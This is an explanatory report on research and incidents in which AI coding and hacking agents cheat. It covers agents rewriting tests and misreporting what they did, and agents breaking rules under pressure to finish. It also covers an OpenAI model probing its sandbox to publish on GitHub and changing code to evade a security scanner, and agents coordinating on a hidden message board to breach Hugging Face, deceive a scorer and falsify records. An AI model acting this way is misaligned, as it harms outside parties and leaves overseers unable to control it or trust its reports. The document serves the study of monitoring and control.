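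Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected answer in a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different answer, so the tests contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. The larger set contains 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench. The researchers ran both the original fix and an empty fix against the altered tests for these bugs, and threw out any task that either fix passed. They did not run this check on the smaller set, which contains 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench.

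The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Part of the gap may come from the harness, because agents had tools on SWE-bench but could only submit code on LiveCodeBench. When Zhong and colleagues added tools on LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more.

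GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a range of ways, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests. Making the tests read-only therefore greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 but left other methods open. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

Some of these passes may result from misunderstandings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 said its change was meant to keep older software working, and the Claude model acting as monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 was making an excuse or had misread the task. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

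### Instructions, retries and a way out

Zhong and colleagues then changed the setup to see what affected cheating. These results are all for the conflicting versions.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
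| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Option to declare the task impossible | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to declare the task impossible | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked for code that passed all the tests, while the strictest told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test. On LiveCodeBench, the strictest instructions nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Tightening the instructions in this way made much less difference on SWE-bench, so developers can't assume that an instruction that works on short problems will work on long ones.

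Allowing repeated submissions increased cheating surprisingly little. If each submission carried the same 33% chance of a cheat, agents allowed ten submissions would cheat in 98% of runs. The actual figure was 38%, which suggests that most agents that cheated did so on their first submission. But agents with tools could test their code before submitting it, so a single submission may have followed many failed attempts.

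The option to declare the task impossible greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI models. In the standard setup, the harness required a fixed number of turns and answered each failed submission with the test results. Even if an agent explained that a test was wrong, as instructed, the harness sent it back to work. With the new option, the run ended as soon as the agent flagged the problem. Much of GPT-5's cheating therefore seems to have depended on having no honest way to finish. The option changed Claude Opus 4.1's behavior far less, so its cheating probably had some other cause.

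### Newer models

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave more recent models programming problems of the same kind, each with one faulty test. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The 7% is lower than most of the *ImpossibleBench* rates but is not clear evidence of progress. GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on short problems with one altered test, and the newer model was also very sensitive to wording. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had neither that sentence nor any teammates' work to look at. *ImpossibleBench* found a similar effect with its loosest instructions.

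Vaid also found that cheating can carry over from one problem to the next. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An agent on a long run keeps much of its history, so an early successful cheat could make later ones more likely.

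A lower cheating rate on a fixed set of problems can also be misleading. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of cheating by coding agents, found that models that solved more of the problems generally cheated less, but it could not rule out that they cheat on harder tasks instead.

### Cheating in hacking exercises

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on exercises in which agents must hack into a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves as a shortcut to the goal. The definition includes failed attempts and does not require intent to deceive.

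All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be.

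AISI used a language model to find the cheats and warns that the model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating and thinks the way developers train their models matters more, but it tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to be sure. In *ImpossibleBench*, the more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

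When asked about their cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called it permitted, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning also often failed to reveal the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides for each action how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

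One exercise was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### 122 runs with live internet access

A more serious case followed within weeks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

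Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions outside the exercise, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These proportions are poor estimates of how often a model would do this, because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected series.

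In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the agents did not break out of their sandboxes.

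AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and partly to the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. A blocked route may therefore have made the behaviour more likely, but it can't fully explain it.

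### What cheating does to capability scores

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks involved cheating, and that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something extreme to gain long-term power.

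Cheats can make up a larger share of successes on long tasks even if agents are no more inclined to cheat on them. In the model of competing outcomes, each attempt has probability p of ending in a proper solution and q of ending in a forbidden one, so the share of successes that are cheats is q/(p + q). If q is 1% and p is 20%, about one success in 21 is a cheat. If the task is so hard that p is also 1%, half of them are. An unchecked success is therefore the weakest evidence of a proper solution on the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best models.

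GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. Its 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs with detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
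| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as successes. With β = 1, METR's curve gives h = t · P/(1 − P), where h is the horizon, t is the task length and P is the success rate, so the horizon is about 11, 32 or 64 hours. A flatter curve with β = 0.7 spreads these figures further apart, to about 9, 43 and 116 hours.

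None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the task properly, but the cheat may have ended a run that would have succeeded later. Counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in the test as skill at the task. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

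The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but had to base this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

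### Does persistence cause the cheating?

Persistence could lead to more cheating just by adding attempts, or repeated failure and pressure to continue could make the agent more likely to cheat on each attempt. Limiting attempts would help in both cases, but changing the instructions that pressure the agent to continue would help only in the second.

To separate the effect of pressure from the effect of more attempts, researchers could give one model the same tasks in solvable and impossible versions, vary the limit on attempts, and instruct the model to keep going in only some of the runs. If pressure matters, the model should cheat more when it has this instruction, even over the same number of attempts. Each existing experiment covers only part of this design.

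*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varied the pressure on agents to finish a task. It gave 12 open models office tasks from 97 scenarios in simulated organisations. An agent could complete each task only by breaking a rule, such as by releasing a payment that still needed a second signature. In the persistent condition, the instructions told the agent to see the task through, and the harness sent it back up to six times if it stopped early. Violations of rules in company documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of rules stated by the user rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations in the persistent condition, the agent had seen the rule before it first used one of the work tools.

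The persistent agents also did more work, with a median of 41 tool calls per run instead of 22. If every call carried the same chance of a violation, the extra calls alone would raise the two rates to about

1 − (1 − 0.322)^(41/22) ≈ 52% and 1 − (1 − 0.047)^(41/22) ≈ 8.6%

Having more chances could therefore explain the whole increase. This calculation is rough because the models varied widely. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

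Other results from the experiment suggest that the instruction itself mattered. Half of the added violations came before the harness first sent the agent back. When the harness sent only an automatic notice, without telling the agent to continue, violations did not differ significantly from the non-persistent condition in 23 of 24 comparisons. However, agents that received only the notice may have stopped again without making many more attempts.

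A similar harness had a larger effect in a smaller experiment, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), where it doubled the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models and three tasks. Among the three open models, the rate rose from 38.9% to 68.8%, but it was only 41.7% when a scripted user repeatedly asked the agent to justify what it had just done. The harness was just as persistent in that condition, so persistence does not inevitably lead to violations. This harness also improved the agents' solutions on a separate capability benchmark. In both experiments, every task with a rule was impossible to complete without breaking it, so the violation rates don't show whether persistence leads to rule-breaking on tasks that can be completed within the rules.

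One of Vaid's experiments gives more direct evidence that failure raises the chance of cheating. After seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed, 14% of agents cheated, while none of the agents that saw no earlier work did. This difference can't be due to agents having more attempts of their own. The teammates' failures may have put pressure on the agents, or shown them that correct code would not pass.

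*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause of cheating inside the models. It identified a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger as failures accumulated in everyday stories without hacking. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the same pattern grew stronger in the turns before the agent cheated. In Qwen3.6-27B, moderately weakening the pattern reduced cheating, which is good evidence that it plays a causal role in that model. Weakening it further made the agent interpret failed tests as passes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that failed without cheating, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

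*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that broke rules only after gathering evidence that the task was infeasible. Without cues that the task was urgent, however, agents at the same dead end refused and explained that no permitted option existed.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used three puzzle games with five difficulty levels and found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder tasks. The two results are compatible. A harder game lowers the chance of an honest win, which leaves more time to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench* that chance is always zero, and a complicated task may make even cheating harder because the agent first has to understand the code. This explanation doesn't fit Wordle, one of the three puzzle games, which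 was made harder by allowing fewer guesses, so any rise in cheating there can't be the result of more attempts.

On solvable tasks, extra chances seem to cause little additional cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) let agents generate several possible actions at each step and pick one. A judge flagged 0.7% of the successful attempts as cheats, compared with 0.9% without the extra options. The judge did not examine failed attempts, which could include cheats that didn't work.

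*Permission Denied* (2026) comes closer to varying solvability, by placing restrictions on coding agents. Agents ran into a blocked action in 14.4% of runs on tasks that the restrictions did not affect, and in 67.8% of runs on tasks that the restrictions made impossible. In runs where agents hit the network block, they had an average of 10.5 requests refused, so they often kept trying. But a refused request is not necessarily an attempt to cheat, and the paper describes these results as associations, not causes.

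Agents also cheat when the intended route is open. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the cheating rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction about valid methods lowered the average by only six points. The rate was 16.3% on a task whose data contained no signal, where an honest agent could presumably do no better than guess. How easy a shortcut is to find may therefore matter as much as whether the intended route is open.

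Failure and pressure to continue probably raise the chance of cheating on a given attempt, at least in some models, but these experiments don't show by how much. OpenAI's figures on budgets and unsolved tasks in the Hugging Face intrusion come from a single incident, not a controlled experiment.

### How far the results apply to ordinary use

These tests may overstate what agents do in everyday work. In the 122 runs, AISI switched off the developers' filters, gave the agents internet access and asked them to hack. It did not specifically tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI says the public can't buy the models in this configuration, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It also can't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

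This is a strong reason not to use the 10 runs in 122 to predict how often commercial products will attack someone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the agents' willingness to break rules. The filters are meant to block dangerous hacking and would not necessarily make an agent more willing to report failure. The *Unfinished-Bench* tasks involved ordinary office work, and agents still broke nearly a third of the document rules without any added persistence.

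Those office tasks were also artificial because everyone who could approve an exception was away and the agent had no way to send a request. Its only acceptable choice was to leave the work unfinished and report back, while most workplaces offer more options. All the models were open ones, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial agents.

How often an agent cheats overall also depends on the share of its tasks that are impossible. If one task in 50 is impossible and an agent cheats on half of those, it cheats on 1% of all its tasks for that reason. *ImpossibleBench* would give the same agent a cheating rate of 50%. Both figures would be correct, but the 1% figure depends on how often users unknowingly ask for something impossible, which none of these experiments measured. AISI accidentally set impossible tasks at least twice, and it is now adding checks that its tasks can be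 solved by the intended route.

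## Two incidents with highly persistent OpenAI models

Researchers sometimes set impossible tasks to see whether models will break rules. In 2026, OpenAI's models got past the company's own restrictions during work with a different purpose. One model published its results on a public website against instructions, and in July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### An hour spent on publishing a result

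In an internal evaluation, the long-running OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture worked on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside sites, so the model looked for a weakness in it, found one after an hour, and published its entry.

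OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The entry revealed only a better training schedule, but closing it would have been just as late if it had revealed something confidential.

Earlier models had apparently also decided to post on GitHub, but they gave up on the public submission. The new model may therefore have been no worse at following instructions, only more likely to keep trying. It may also have been better at finding weaknesses, and OpenAI's account does not show how much of the difference came from persistence and how much from skill.

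The conflicting instructions may excuse the model's choice of GitHub, but not what it did in the hour that followed, because a sandbox that blocks a website is a fairly clear sign that the developers don't want the model to post there.

### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

In OpenAI's other example, a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the model tried to recover them from the servers behind the evaluation. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model changed its code so that it no longer triggered the scanner, and continued. OpenAI does not say whether the model obtained the solutions.

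Each step resembles ordinary programming, as did the edit to a test file in the billing case, but together the steps amount to an attempt to take private answers by evading a security check. OpenAI concludes that safeguards must also take into account the outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards.

The example only partly supports this conclusion. The scanner flagged one of the steps, and the model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. Someone who read those comments could have stopped the run without piecing the sequence together. Looking at the whole sequence matters more when a model doesn't explain what it is doing.

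### The pause and the replay test

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions, added the monitor that reads whole runs, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. Then, with the new safeguards on, it replayed a small set of past tasks in which the model had misbehaved.

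According to OpenAI, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. In one missed case, the model started a second copy of a coding tool with looser permissions than the task required. On another task, after a resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines that belonged to other employees. In a third case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

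Only the time-out prevented that last action from doing harm. OpenAI does not explain how it judged severity. If it judged by actual damage, a monitor could miss dangerous actions and still do well in the test.

OpenAI also does not say how many runs the model made, how many went wrong, how many bad actions the replay contained, or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. "Considerably more" could mean eight bad actions caught out of ten, or 80 out of 200. The replay was not an exact repetition, because the model doesn't always take the same actions twice.

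OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been behind the attack on Hugging Face. The new safeguards were not in use during the attack. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) explains that it had deliberately left them off to test the models' hacking ability.

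### A benchmark with broken tasks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that particular flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, which proves the attack worked.

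The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They explain that it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. For instance, a flaw may make a program crash without letting an attacker read its data. The benchmark's creators did not intend to include impossible tasks, but they could not easily identify them all.

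OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, gives a lower figure. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The estimate of 30% to 40% would make about 270 to 360 tasks impossible, so models must have found correct answers to at least 70 tasks that it counts as impossible. They may have found the hidden string some other way, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found it. The 30% to 40% estimate may also be too high.

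### From missing files to a message board

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The package server in the table is a shared service that the agents could download software from.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to break into the package server, then left notes for each other on it | |
| 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | A team noticed the notes and the internet access |
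| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert but let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Staff rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

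The activity in May began with training tasks that were accidentally impossible. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it could not reach. It reasoned at length, then tried and failed to break into the package server. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on that server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own requests.

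OpenAI's repairs in early July erased the messages. From 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately. One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, was tasked with exploiting a flaw in one part of a program. The rest of the program discarded that part's output, so the flaw could not reveal the hidden string.

PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could leave entries on the package server, then worked for another seven hours before concluding that the task was impossible. By then it had noticed other agents using the same server. It reasoned that some of them might have similar tasks, so it left a message asking them for ideas but did not ask a person.

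Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the board that PHASEONE10841 had started. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They were still a small minority of all the agents, at most 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more.

The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden string for any task without exploiting the flaw. They could have submitted those strings and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had found the string improperly. They spent the following days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI was not using.

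### Persistence beyond a single run

The message board let the search continue after an agent's token budget ran out. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 posted its first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor then coordinated hundreds of agents, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

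Some experiments would have been impossible for a lone agent, because an agent had to submit its answer to learn how the scoring worked, and submitting ended its run. Agents could use the board to arrange for information to reach the others after they had stopped. Several accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to do this. Agents whose job was to recruit volunteers looked for others with little budget left and sometimes pressured them.

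A stopping rule based on an agent's own chance of success doesn't describe this behaviour well. Under such a rule, agents with hopeless tasks would stop, but some continued for the sake of others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run for an experiment when others asked, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero.

### The attack and its purpose

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next morning, the agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, and about 700 took part overall.

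The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The attack therefore ended without the agents deciding that they had gone too far.

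OpenAI said in its first public account, on 21 July, that the models were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, with many interested in both. It labelled only 21 as interested in helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

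The difference affects what might have prevented the attack. Keeping the answers off Hugging Face would have removed the agents' reason to go there only if they had just wanted answers, which they could already work out. Telling the agents clearly how OpenAI would score the test might have done more, although they might also have learned that they could cheat without risk.

### Agents that objected

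Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent was uploading malicious data to Hugging Face. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

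Agents could also stop one another's plans by objecting on the board. During the break-in, one agent found that it could send emails from a compromised account and considered asking a researcher for access to private data. It asked the other agents for consent. One of them called the plan social engineering and vetoed it, and the first agent complied.

None of them told a person, though a search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task. Others, including one that noted it had no user to notify, saw no way to report and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

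This result is hard to interpret without knowing what options the agents had. Neither investigation describes a button or command for reporting a broken task. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could declare a task impossible, so some of these agents might have used such an option. But by the time of the attack, many had already concluded that their task was impossible and had chosen to keep looking for a way to pass.

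OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. That search would also have missed any agents that behaved most reassuringly, by recognising that a task was impossible, saying so and stopping. The one refusal in about 1,300 transcripts therefore doesn't show how often agents would refuse.

### Evidence that persistence mattered

The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

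(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that most agents on the board could not finish their work properly, but it does not show that failure made them more willing to break rules. The simple model of repeated attempts predicts a large gap even if that willingness never changes, because agents with impossible tasks search for longer.

OpenAI also found that agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board. It gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its public products allow. This finding looks more like the result of an experiment, because OpenAI set the budgets. But agents with larger budgets also had more chances to find the board and were still running when it was busiest. Random assignment of budgets would rule out differences in the tasks as an explanation, but OpenAI does not say whether it assigned them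 randomly.

The effect of persistence is also difficult to separate from the effect of the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for work with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off. We can't tell which model's agents were more likely to join the attack because we don't know how many of each OpenAI launched.

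The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 attackers did not make independent decisions and are in some respects closer to a single observation. A different first message, or a server on which agents could not see each other's activity, might have prevented the attack. To find out which conditions were necessary, OpenAI would have to repeat the test with solvable tasks, with smaller budgets, and without communication between agents.

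### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The company let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report does not give their reasons.

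On 5 July, after the server broke down, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see why it mattered. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June.

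The repairs also treated the problem as a server fault and left the agents' behaviour unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board was active. Less than a day after the new runs began, agents were communicating again, this time by a different method.

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

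Staff had also raised concerns before the incident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report that two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen messages describing the employees' worries, but the claim that OpenAI added no further security measures comes from the employees.

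Better monitoring would probably have given an earlier alarm. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, covering a post the company published on 29 October, reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during these evaluations. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity and found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

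The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack and led staff to the right evaluation, but they let it continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most serious alerts and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, so this change addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than a faster monitor does.

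### A rare combination or a learned habit

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. This explanation is plausible for the attack on Hugging Face, which was far larger than anything OpenAI had seen before.

The conditions were not rare. At least a fifth of the benchmark's tasks may have been impossible, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved generally tended to set up improvised message boards. AISI also saw agents use instructions that earlier agents had left in public. If each condition is common, they will occur together again unless developers remove at least one of them.

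OpenAI's own evidence on training also counts against the idea that the behavior was accidental. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option to set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and also received a reward.

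These examples are more direct evidence than the speedrun case that training can teach a model to work around restrictions. OpenAI reviewed past reasoning and found that cheating increased during the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

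Reward is a likely cause of the rising trend during training, because OpenAI found that training rewarded the forbidden actions themselves. The trend alone would not prove this, since a model also becomes more capable during training and may simply succeed more often. Much of what OpenAI counted as cheating was milder, such as finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI points out that users often want a model to look for shortcuts.

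Training may also explain the cooperation. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official tool and thinks they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Such cooperation is useful when agents share a legitimate task, but on the board it meant that one agent's discovery quickly reached hundreds of others.

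Other critics place more of the blame on the company. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, argues that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that AI companies should learn from how aviation and nuclear engineering build in several independent protections. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July fit his criticism, but OpenAI's evidence that the models learned this habit would still matter at a more careful company, because the models would still have it.

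### How serious a warning it was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went much further in a personal essay. She wrote that this incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cases of cheating publicly known six months earlier, which had mostly involved single agents that edited tests or read answer files. She expects that by about February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. These copies could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

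Her argument is based on how much changed at once. More than a thousand agents cooperated, their projects continued beyond individual runs, and they worked on ways to falsify their own records. Agents falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the only falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

The same investigation also contains evidence against such a severe reading. The agents were trying to pass a test, and what they concealed was hidden almost entirely from an automated scorer. They seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and they wrote openly about their plans. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying hard to be secretive, but replies that they could easily have used the same methods on human investigators.

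The disagreement therefore depends on whether agents that deceive a scorer would also deceive people who stood in the way of a goal. These logs don't contain enough evidence to settle that, because the agents rarely faced the choice. "Halfway" also implies a scale that nobody has measured. Still, agents can cause serious damage without wanting power, as these agents did when they compromised another company while pursuing marks in a test.

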